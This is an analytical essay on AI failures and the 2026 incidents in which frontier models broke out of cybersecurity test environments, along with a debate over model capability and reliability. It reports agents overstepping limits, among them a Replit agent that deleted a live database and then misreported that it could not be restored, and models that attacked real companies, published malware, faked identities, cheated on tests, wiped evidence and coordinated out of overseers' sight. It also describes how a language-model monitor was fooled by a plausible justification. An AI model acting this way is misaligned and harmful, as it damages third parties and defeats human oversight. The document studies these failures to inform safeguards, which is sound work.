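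The model's errors made the bot a poor product in 2024, but officials who had read the test results chose to keep it, and it stayed online for almost two more years. By 4 February 2026 the administration of a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had taken it down, and Mamdani had called it "functionally unusable". The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reported that building the bot's foundations had cost nearly $600,000. The article doesn't identify any business that broke the law on the bot's advice, so the documented damage is the money spent.

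### A consultancy, doctors' notes and a deleted database

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the system that automates penalties for people on welfare. Deloitte's team used AI to complete and format the footnotes, and to shorten a summary of Deanna Amato's lawsuit, in which the Federal Court ruled against Robodebt. In August 2025 a newspaper asked about four cited academic works that didn't look right. In a letter to the finance department, Deloitte (2025) confirmed that the AI tools had produced citation errors and said a further check had found more.

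According to that letter, dated 2 September, the staff had all been trained to use AI responsibly and had reviewed its output but missed some errors. Six weeks later the firm's chief executive gave a less favourable account. Deloitte's *Apology* (2025) accepts that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Deloitte refunded A$97,587 of a A$440,000 contract, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). The scandal doesn't seem to have led the whole industry to check its footnotes, because Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI*, describes a report from a rival firm with the same problem.

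Deloitte's own AI platform used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 Turbo was already more than two years old, and far better models were available. An institution can therefore keep making an old model's mistakes long after the developer has released a replacement.

Speech-recognition software can also invent text, even during silence. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes a 2024 study of Whisper, a model OpenAI released in 2022. Researchers used it to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, an archive of speech by people with a language disorder. About 1 per cent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. The paper reports that 38 per cent of these inventions, from about 50 clips, were harmful, for instance because they added violence. The model's error is the main cause here, since a reader who has only the transcript can't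 tell that a fluent sentence was never spoken.

An AI scribe turns a doctor's conversation with a patient into a medical note. When Ontario tested scribes for its doctors, nine of the 20 products it went on to approve had invented information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned, and 12 had recorded the wrong drug (CanHealth's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026)). The province's auditor found that 11 of the 20 vendors had supplied no outside audit or security certificate, and five had not supplied the required risk and privacy assessments. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) concludes that the scribes "were not evaluated adequately".

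Stephen Crawford, the responsible minister, replied that the errors had occurred in testing, not with patients (HR Reporter, *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*). He was right that simulated patients can't be harmed, but a test is supposed to keep bad products out, and the evaluators had noted these errors during selection.

An agent can do damage before anyone has read its output. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin wrote on X that a Replit coding agent had deleted his live database, with records on more than 1,200 executives, after he had told it to change nothing. The agent then wrongly reported that the data couldn't be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would keep test databases separate from live ones. The model was at fault for not following the instruction, but a better product wouldn't have let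 it delete live data. Accounts of the agents that entered real companies' systems in 2026 describe the same two failings, in the model and in the barriers around it.

| Incident | System | Who answered for it | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mata v. Avianca** | ChatGPT, early 2023 | Two lawyers and their firm | Careless user |
| **Bereavement fare** | Unidentified chatbot, 2022 | Air Canada | Poor product |
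| **Business advice in New York** | City chatbot, 2023 | No individual, though the city lost its money | Poor product |
| **Whisper transcripts** | Speech model from 2022, tested by 2024 | Nobody | Model's error |
| **Deloitte's footnotes** | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and ChatGPT, 2025 | Deloitte | Institution that skipped checks |
| **Ontario's scribes** | 20 products, up to summer 2025 | Nobody so far | Institution that waived checks |
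| **Deleted database** | Replit's agent, 2025 | Replit | Poor product |
| **Crown prosecutor** | AI search answer, 2026 | The prosecutor | Careless user |
| **Victim statement** | Copilot, in a 2026 judgment | The police officer | Careless user |

Most of these labels are debatable, because nearly every case needed both a bad output and somebody who let it through. That fits the critics' view that harm comes from a combination of unreliable systems and misplaced trust. The cases give less support to their claim that companies escape blame. Air Canada and Deloitte both had to pay, and the lawyers and the police officer weren't scapegoats for a machine they couldn't control. But as far as the record shows, no developer of a language model had to pay anything for these failures.

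### What a list of failures leaves out

More than a billion people now use AI, so a few thousand recorded failures could come from a very reliable technology or a very unreliable one. A list contains only the failures that somebody noticed and wrote down. Errors in court filings are unusually easy to catch because the other side has a motive to look up every case and judges publish their decisions. Nobody is paid to challenge a doctor's notes in the same way. Access to information also affects which court cases are recorded. Charlotin told Robert that his list covers the United States well because court information is more accessible there. In October 2026, the United States accounted for 1,492 of his 2,184 cases, according to Vaquill (2026).

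Publicity also helps a list grow. Charlotin finds some of his cases through referrals, and in the first six months he gave four or five interviews a week. He also adds old cases when he learns of them. His total rose by 1,644 between mid-December 2025 and late November 2026, but his quarterly figures for 2026 add up to only 1,390, so at least 250 of the additions were decisions from 2025 or earlier. The counts for recent quarters will probably rise a little as he learns of more cases, and some of the decline may disappear.

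Some recorded cases may not involve AI. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court dealt with a brief that cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer denied using generative AI to write that part, and the court didn't determine where the citations came from. Newsroom America points out in *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) that a commercial incident tracker still listed the case and named generative AI as the system. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) is stricter and generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party relied on invented material. Matthew Lee says in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) that his 100 entries include suspected and disputed cases.

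General databases also have trouble deciding what counts as an incident. The OECD's international monitor of AI incidents has an entry for Ontario's audit, *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026), although the errors it describes occurred in simulated visits. The entry's summary is labeled "AI generated".

Lists of failures also leave out the people the same tools helped. Lee puts 64 per cent of his entries in a category made up mostly of people without a lawyer. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that such people often turn to AI because they can't get a lawyer. A tenant who won with real citations and an argument ChatGPT suggested wouldn't appear in a list of failures. Counting only failures may make AI look worse for these people than it is, though the help some of them get doesn't excuse a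 product that invents law for someone who can't check it.

### A rate for court filings

A falling count doesn't by itself show that AI-assisted filings are getting more accurate, and neither does a rising one show the opposite. To turn Charlotin's figures into a rate, assume that people filed 2 million AI-assisted documents in the first quarter of 2026 in the courts he covers. Assume also that use grew by 10 per cent between the first quarter and the third. The growth figure is a guess based on a survey that Hicks cites, in which 96 per cent of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. The rates are then

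first quarter: 462 ÷ 2,000,000 = 23 per 100,000

third quarter: 376 ÷ 2,200,000 = 17 per 100,000

The number of cases fell by 19 per cent, and the rate fell by 26 per cent. Even if the 2 million figure were wrong by a factor of ten, the rate would still have fallen by 26 per cent, because the figure cancels out when one quarter's rate is divided by the other's. But the fall depends on the growth in use, and if use had fallen by a fifth instead, the rate would have been roughly flat.

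These rates cover only recorded failures, and courts don't catch every error. If they caught one in ten during the first quarter, the true rate would have been 231 per 100,000. If the errors became subtler and courts caught only one in 20 by the third quarter, the true rate would have risen to 342 per 100,000 while the recorded count fell.

That could happen if lawyers learn to remove only the errors that are easy to find. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware ruling of 13 November 2026 on a lawyer who removed fabricated quotation marks from a brief but left in the false statements of law. A program that checks whether each cited case exists would have missed those statements. Charlotin's explanation for the decline, that the models have improved, is still the simplest, but his figures can't rule out this alternative.

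Scientific papers allow a better estimate, because their references can be counted. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They counted only the increase in untraceable references over the level before ChatGPT, because some were already untraceable then. By August 2025 the share of invented references ranged from 0.21 per cent on bioRxiv, which hosts biology preprints, to 1.91 per cent on SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law. They estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025 in the four collections they studied.

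Most of the affected papers contained only a few invented references among many real ones, so a handful of frauds can't explain the total. Journal checks did little to help. When Zhao and colleagues followed biology preprints into journals, 85.3 per cent of the invented references were still there after publication. These findings support the critics more strongly than any single scandal, because they cover an entire literature in which people are supposed to check their sources. Even on SSRN, however, about 98 references in 100 were unaffected.

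### Old models and current ones

Incident lists seldom show whether the model that failed was old or current. Some of Charlotin's entries list the AI tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Existing repeated measurements suggest improvement, with large differences between products. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an early test in which GPT-3.5 invented 55 per cent of its citations and GPT-4 invented 18 per cent. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent in specialised legal research tools, even though these look up documents before they answer. The tasks were different, so these numbers don't form a trend.

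A larger test from March 2026 checked 69,557 citations from ten commercial models and found that improvement depended on the provider. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that none of the models added formal citations to any of 3,030 answers unless someone asked for them. When at least three models gave the same citation, it was accurate 95.6 per cent of the time. A law firm could use such agreement as an easy first check, though looking up the case takes even less effort.

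Better models don't guarantee fewer errors in use. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references rose most steeply from mid-2024, when models were already much better than the ChatGPT that Schwartz had used. More researchers were using them by then, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that new AI search and research assistants had made it easier to generate citations. Their data end in August 2025, before the decline Charlotin recorded, so references in 2026 papers may have improved too.

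Speech recognition systems have kept their old fault of inventing text for longer. In a 2025 test, a later version of Whisper, large-v3, wrote text for 40.3 per cent of recordings that contained no speech, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that, on a different set of noise recordings, four other speech systems did so for 25 to 36 per cent, while a system designed to detect its own uncertainty did so for 4.5 per cent. Developers can therefore fix much of this problem, but a clinic benefits only if its supplier has done so.

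None of these measurements covers the strongest models of late 2026, for which controlled tests of consistency are a better guide than any list of incidents. Ontario's results for its AI scribes apply to tools in use up to summer 2025, and participants in a discussion at the C.D. Howe Institute (2026) noted how quickly such tools change. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that the original test used just two simulated conversations. The province could easily run the same two through this year's versions, and add some more with long silences.

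## Two explanations of the 2026 break-ins by AI agents

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Many people who fear superintelligence saw the break-ins as an early example of machines escaping control, while several critics thought the companies had mishandled their own software and then dramatised the result. Anthropic has published enough detail about its cases for readers to check both explanations.

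### What the models did

Anthropic's cases all began as "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and find hidden information. Developers use these exercises to learn how dangerous a model could be before they release it, so they turn off the safeguards that normally block attacks. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts described a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment, had left the connection open, and neither company noticed for months.

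Four versions of Anthropic's model, Claude, got out this way. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, downloaded users' data and deleted an account. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it within an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. When an unreleased research model's target machine shut down on schedule, the model broke into a neighbouring system unrelated to the exercise. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to quit. When the quit command didn't work, it entered a stranger's system.

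Meta and Google gave similar explanations for their cases. Willison (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that Gemini entered three websites in May during another of Irregular's tests, and that Google said the model took the sites to be part of the test. Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026) says that Gemini reportedly retrieved no information.

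An open connection doesn't explain the OpenAI break-in, because an OpenAI agent reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). The company's models then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a test (Fortune, 2026).

It also does not explain a case at the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. *‘Going rogue’* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how an agent there invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

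### The critics' account

Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender responded in MIT Technology Review on 22 September with "Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype". They argue that talk of "rogue models" attributes companies' actions to their products, advertises those products as superhuman, and helps the companies avoid answering for what they did. Bianet's *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026) is a Turkish translation of the essay. The neuroscientist Anil Seth made a similar point to the BBC, saying Anthropic's agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Bode's *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired* found even the OpenAI case fascinating only "as far as software automation goes".

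Much of Anthropic's evidence supports the critics. Its staff asked the models to attack something and set no limits on where they could look for the flag. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. The Opus 4.6 case fits the critics' account best, because the model tried to give up seven more times after its first attempt to do so failed. Anthropic also reported in July that the models in the first three cases used basic techniques against weak defences, which did not require superhuman ability.

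The charge that the companies were advertising their models is weaker. Google said nothing publicly about the May break-ins until the Wall Street Journal reported them in September, and TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accuses it of keeping quiet about them for months. Huo's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (2026) calls Meta's statement brief and vague. Companies that wanted to advertise their models would presumably have said more.

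Anthropic is a better candidate, because it announced its cases itself and compared them favourably with OpenAI's. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes the analyst Chirag Mehta, who joked that the company's message was "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." But six weeks later Anthropic published a much less flattering account of the same models.

The companies could also shift blame just as well with the word "misconfiguration" as with "rogue". In its statement, Meta attributed the error to a contractor, which is an example of Nissenbaum's problem of "many hands". An explanation that mentions only human error can therefore protect a developer too, if the person who made the error works for someone else. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high".

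### Why Anthropic changed its mind

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that surrounds the model and runs the test. Most of the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked described the systems they attacked as part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew its July judgement in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It conceded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

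Bender has warned for years against treating a model's text as a report of its thoughts, and Anthropic made roughly that mistake in its first report. Its researchers corrected the mistake by going back to points in the recorded runs, changing the model's input, and letting it continue from there many times.

The researchers concluded that the models were misaligned, meaning that they behaved in ways their developers didn't intend or want. One problem was "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. During its run, Mythos 5 clearly labelled about 1 per cent of the results as signs of a real system. When the researchers showed each result separately to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged 79 per cent of them to be signs of a real system.

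The other problem was recklessness, or pressing on with a task even when that could do harm. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the researchers added stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the test stayed at about 45 per cent. If the model had attacked because it falsely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the software by its original route, and in 22 per cent of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do it instead.

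Opus 4.7 behaved differently. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, and the model still engaged with the company's system in about two-thirds of reruns. A notice on the system that access wasn't permitted cut this to 23 per cent, and most of that was harmless reading. A note from the operator cut it to zero. Its problem was easier to fix than Mythos 5's because somebody could have put that note in the original prompt.

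Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, no coordination between agents, and no goal beyond the assigned exercise, so these cases bear little resemblance to a machine plotting against its makers. But Ahmed reports that agents in the British tests wiped evidence of what they had done, and Fortune reports that OpenAI's models used an internal message board to help each other without the company's knowledge.

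### Different models in the same faulty test

The two explanations imply different results when several models face the same misconfiguration. If the misconfiguration fully explains the break-ins, the models should all do about equally badly. Anthropic tested eight models in a simulation of the faulty exercise, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Sonnet 5 did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system, in 12 per cent of runs, while Mythos 5 did so in 82 per cent.

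A fault common to every run can't explain that difference. But a critic could accept the result and call the model a defective product, like a car with worse brakes than another model, and Anthropic's account of the training supports this. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them on tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. The version trained without those tasks scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now says that leaving the tasks out was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour, which gives Bender and Gebru a clear example of a corporate decision behind a machine's misconduct.

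The experiment has limits. An automated tester was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably too high. In every harmful run, the model also treated the situation as fake in some way, this time correctly. Anthropic is cautious about the exact ranking of its models, though Mythos 5 was much worse than its successors in each of the main tests of willingness to break out or do harm. Anthropic was also investigating itself, but it has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, access to its transcripts and staff for a separate investigation.

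Repairing the test but leaving the task impossible would better distinguish the two accounts. Researchers would close the connection, state in the prompt which systems were in scope, and make the quit command work. If a model then gave up, the result would support the critics, while an attempt to break out would support the misalignment account.

Anthropic's results come close to this and differ by model. When researchers gave the research model a way to quit without penalty, it always quit within four turns of finding its target gone. In separate, ordinary programming tasks that no model could finish without crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross one in 59 per cent of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, never did.

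| | People misused an unreliable tool | The model was misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's tests had an open internet connection** | Explains it | Doesn't explain it |
| **Opus 4.6 carried on after trying to quit** | Explains most of it, since the quit command was broken | Explains why it never questioned its authority to attack |
| **Mythos 5 carried on despite signs that its target was real** | Explains it only as a defect from training | Explains it |
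| **Models behaved differently in the same test** | Explains it only as a difference between products | Explains it |
| **OpenAI's agent broke out of a closed test** | Explains the weak containment | Explains the attempt |
| **Google and Meta disclosed little** | Explains it | Has no bearing on it |

### What each account would have companies change

On the critics' account, companies should isolate their tests, check the isolation before they start, and tell the model which systems it may touch. Outsiders would also have to enforce these steps. In her letter, Senator Blunt Rochester calls for federal standards for testing and containment, and a duty to disclose. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) reports that Gebru wants companies held liable under existing laws.

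If the misalignment account is right, the model itself needs to change. Anthropic has been removing training tasks that reward cheating and adding ones that reward stopping. Some people want more time for this work, and Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* said the break-ins had made a slowdown look imminent. Anthropic cites the break-ins as one reason it supports slowing the pace of development.

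Neither set of changes would be enough alone. A closed connection didn't stop OpenAI's agent. Mythos 5.1, the improved model, still did severe harm in 33 per cent of runs of the simulated exercise, so a company that relied on the model's training and left the connection open would be taking a large risk.

Anthropic found that more monitoring, an obvious addition, could also fail. One of its monitors, a language model, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the written explanation that everything was simulated. Without that explanation, it flagged about half. People also miss errors that come with a plausible justification, so replacing a human checker with a machine doesn't remove the problem.

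### Skilled and unreliable at once

The runs behind Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions, and kept finding new approaches after dozens had failed. But the same model couldn't reliably follow a simple instruction. When the researchers reminded it to touch only the systems named in its task, it stopped at once 90 per cent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent of the time if three turns of its own activity had followed the reminder.

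That is brittleness in the critics' sense, because a small change in timing undid an instruction that otherwise worked. But the critics have no good word for the skill that made this fault dangerous. A weaker model with the same fault would never have got its software into the repository. The usual warnings about superintelligence don't fit well either, since they tend to describe a machine that pursues its goal consistently, and one well-timed sentence was usually enough to stop this model.

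The research model shows how misleading a single run can be. In July, Anthropic took some comfort from the fact that its most recent model had recognised a real company and stopped unprompted. When the researchers reran that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If each further ten actions gave it the same independent chance of stopping, the probability that it would stop within 100 actions would be

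1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 43 per cent

If its decisions depended heavily on its earlier ones, as the experiment with reminders suggests for Mythos 5, it might have continued for much longer.

Even the overall failure rate depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, which would be an excellent record for software that assesses benefit claims. But most of those runs presumably didn't combine a task the model couldn't finish with a way out of the test. The simulated exercise combined both, and in it Mythos 5 caused severe harm about four times out of five.

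## What tests show about capability and reliability

Controlled tests found the same mix of skill and unreliability in other models from late 2026. By then, critics who called AI unreliable had much better evidence than those who called it incapable.

### Capability in late 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes up to a given value can differ from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's Claude models. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof was written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Williams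 (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, points out that the proof, at 17 million lines, is probably longer than all the Lean code people have written.

Nobody could have read the whole proof in a day, but programs could check it, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers confirmed that the code proved the hypothesis exactly as experts had already stated it in Lean's main library, so Alpöge hadn't proved an easier theorem with the same name. Several independent proof checkers accepted every step. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reported that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a proof that assumes its own conclusion.

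Bender and Hanna's objection to the GPT-4 results doesn't apply here, because a model can't have copied a proof that nobody had found, and anyone with enough computing power can check this one.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. AI results accounted for nearly all of them. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so a fast computer search for counterexamples would not explain most of what AI resolved.

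The solutions to hundreds of open problems that OpenAI released on 6 October refute the claim that language models only recombine text and can't solve new problems. Some of the solutions used known methods. The mathematician Roman Sauer found a favourite trick of his in two of them. He told Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that the two problems "could not be farther apart" and called the solutions "deeply creative". He also repeated a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. If using a known method somewhere unexpected counts as mere recombination, then a good deal of human mathematics does too.

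Tests of computer work support the same conclusion. METR, an independent evaluator, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and they estimate that it now doubles every 3.6 months.

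In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, about its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network built for practising attacks. Both OpenAI models broke into it unaided in every run that finished, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The network was hardened and had no planted way in, and the models did original security research to find one. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error had given them extra access at the start, so a well-guarded company might withstand the same attack.

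The models still do badly at some work that calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models heavily on coding and mathematics because a computer can mark the answers, and nobody has an equally good way to mark a research plan. The prediction that language models won't lead to superintelligence is therefore doubtful but not yet refuted.

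### The dispute over "stochastic parrots"

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together" pieces of language from its training data, without reference to meaning. "Haphazardly" describes the model's output, so a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, would be evidence against it. Whether the model refers to meaning is a separate question and harder to test.

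*Climbing towards NLU*, an earlier paper that Bender wrote with the linguist Alexander Koller in 2020, gives the clearest reasoning behind the claim about meaning. They imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which words tend to follow which, and eventually impersonates one of them. It handles small talk well, but then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't say anything useful because it has never seen a stick or a bear.

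In this story, the octopus's lack of understanding shows when it meets a new problem. By that standard, models that solve new problems are not like the octopus. Bender could answer that formal mathematics is the ideal subject for an octopus, because Lean checks whether symbols follow from other symbols, which doesn't require knowing what a prime number is. That answer is good for proofs but weaker for the cyber range, where a model had to infer the state of unfamiliar machines from their responses.

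In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on written lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or that there was a board. It learned to propose legal moves almost every time. The researchers could tell from the model's internal activity which squares each player held. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model proposed moves that were legal in the new position, which showed that it had built a representation of the board and was using it to choose moves.

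Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar experiment with ordinary language. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, it often represented possible rhymes for the second line before starting that line. In one case the planned word was "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed it, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

These experiments are good evidence against the view that a model has learned only which word tends to come next. They don't show that a model understands Othello or rabbits as a person does, and an Othello board is far simpler than the world. But a lack of human understanding isn't enough to support Bender's account. If a model keeps track of the things its text is about and uses that record to choose its words, the claim that it works "without any reference to meaning" is true only under a narrow definition of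 meaning.

In January 2026, Bender still held that models only manipulate linguistic form. That may be right as philosophy of language, but no test result could change the position, so it can't be used to predict what the systems will fail to do. Many readers have used the phrase "stochastic parrots" to make such predictions.

Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the 2021 paper, has published an essay titled *AI is not a stochastic parrot*. The title is correct about the AI agents of late 2026. The 2021 paper described a model trained to predict text. Developers now also reward models for reaching right answers, and an agent can run its code, detect errors and try again, so its output depends on much more than how often words appeared together on the internet.

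The paper's argument about readers doesn't depend on these test results. People still treat fluent text as though someone had vouched for it, and they may have more reason to when the model can prove theorems, even if the text is wrong.

### How consistent the best models are

The most useful recent test of reliability deliberately uses questions that people find simple. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, gave 18 models 544 such questions. On a single try, the five best models each answered 96 to 98 per cent of them correctly. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of each question, they averaged 86 per cent.

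A model that was wrong on about 3 per cent of single tries failed at least once on about 14 per cent of questions over repeated tries. If its mistakes had all been on the same few questions, the two figures would have been almost the same. The mistakes were spread over many questions that it usually got right, so a user can't simply learn which ones to avoid. This inconsistency is brittleness in the strict sense, and some of the strongest models available still show it.

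The test doesn't measure an everyday error rate, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, so an office that only processes text might see far fewer. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst, which fairly describes the gap between the mathematics results and the results here.

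*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports on the use of agents by OpenAI's own staff. In October 2026 the agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Even when working for some of the most experienced AI users in the world, the agents left more than half of the tasks unfinished or needed help with them. But the rate had doubled in seven months, so criticism based on the March figure would be out of date by October.

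Even in mathematics, the success rate is low. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October release covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems its model had attempted, or 9 per cent. The release included partial solutions, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. A success rate of 9 per cent would be a scandal in a benefits office, but it hardly matters to mathematicians, because the results are still cheap. The paper very roughly estimates the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 for each result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each problem in the release cost about 11 times that, or $1,100 to $11,000, which is little for an answer to a question that experts had been unable to settle.

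### What a time horizon leaves out

A 27-hour time horizon means that a model is predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person 27 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that testers give each model many tasks of different lengths, fit a curve to its successes and failures, and find the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. The result doesn't show that the model can work alone for 27 hours or be trusted with a day's work.

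The horizon shrinks quickly if the user wants better odds. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 25 minutes at 80 per cent, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted at the time. The same curve gives a rough idea of what happens at 99 per cent. A 50 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 1, 80 per cent means 4 to 1, and 99 per cent means 99 to 1. On METR's curve, cutting the task's length by a fixed factor always multiplies the odds by the same amount. For GPT-5, tasks had to be 5.5 times shorter for the odds to improve fourfold (137 ÷ 25 ≈ 5.5). Improving them 99-fold takes about 3.3 such cuts, since 4^3.3 is about 99, which gives

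137 minutes ÷ 5.5^3.3 ≈ half a minute

If the best models of November 2026 had curves of the same shape, a horizon of 27 hours would fall to about five hours at 80 per cent success and about six minutes at 99 per cent. These figures are probably too low. METR (2026) warns that its curve depends heavily on how models do on very easy tasks, which tends to raise the 50 per cent horizon and lower the 80 per cent one. METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, but it expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar pace to the others.

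The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Equal multiples of the time horizon may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

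A 50 per cent horizon reflects a model's average success across tasks, and its reliability can vary from one task to another. On tasks of about GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. An employer who learned which tasks the model did reliably could get a success rate well above 50 per cent by giving it only those.

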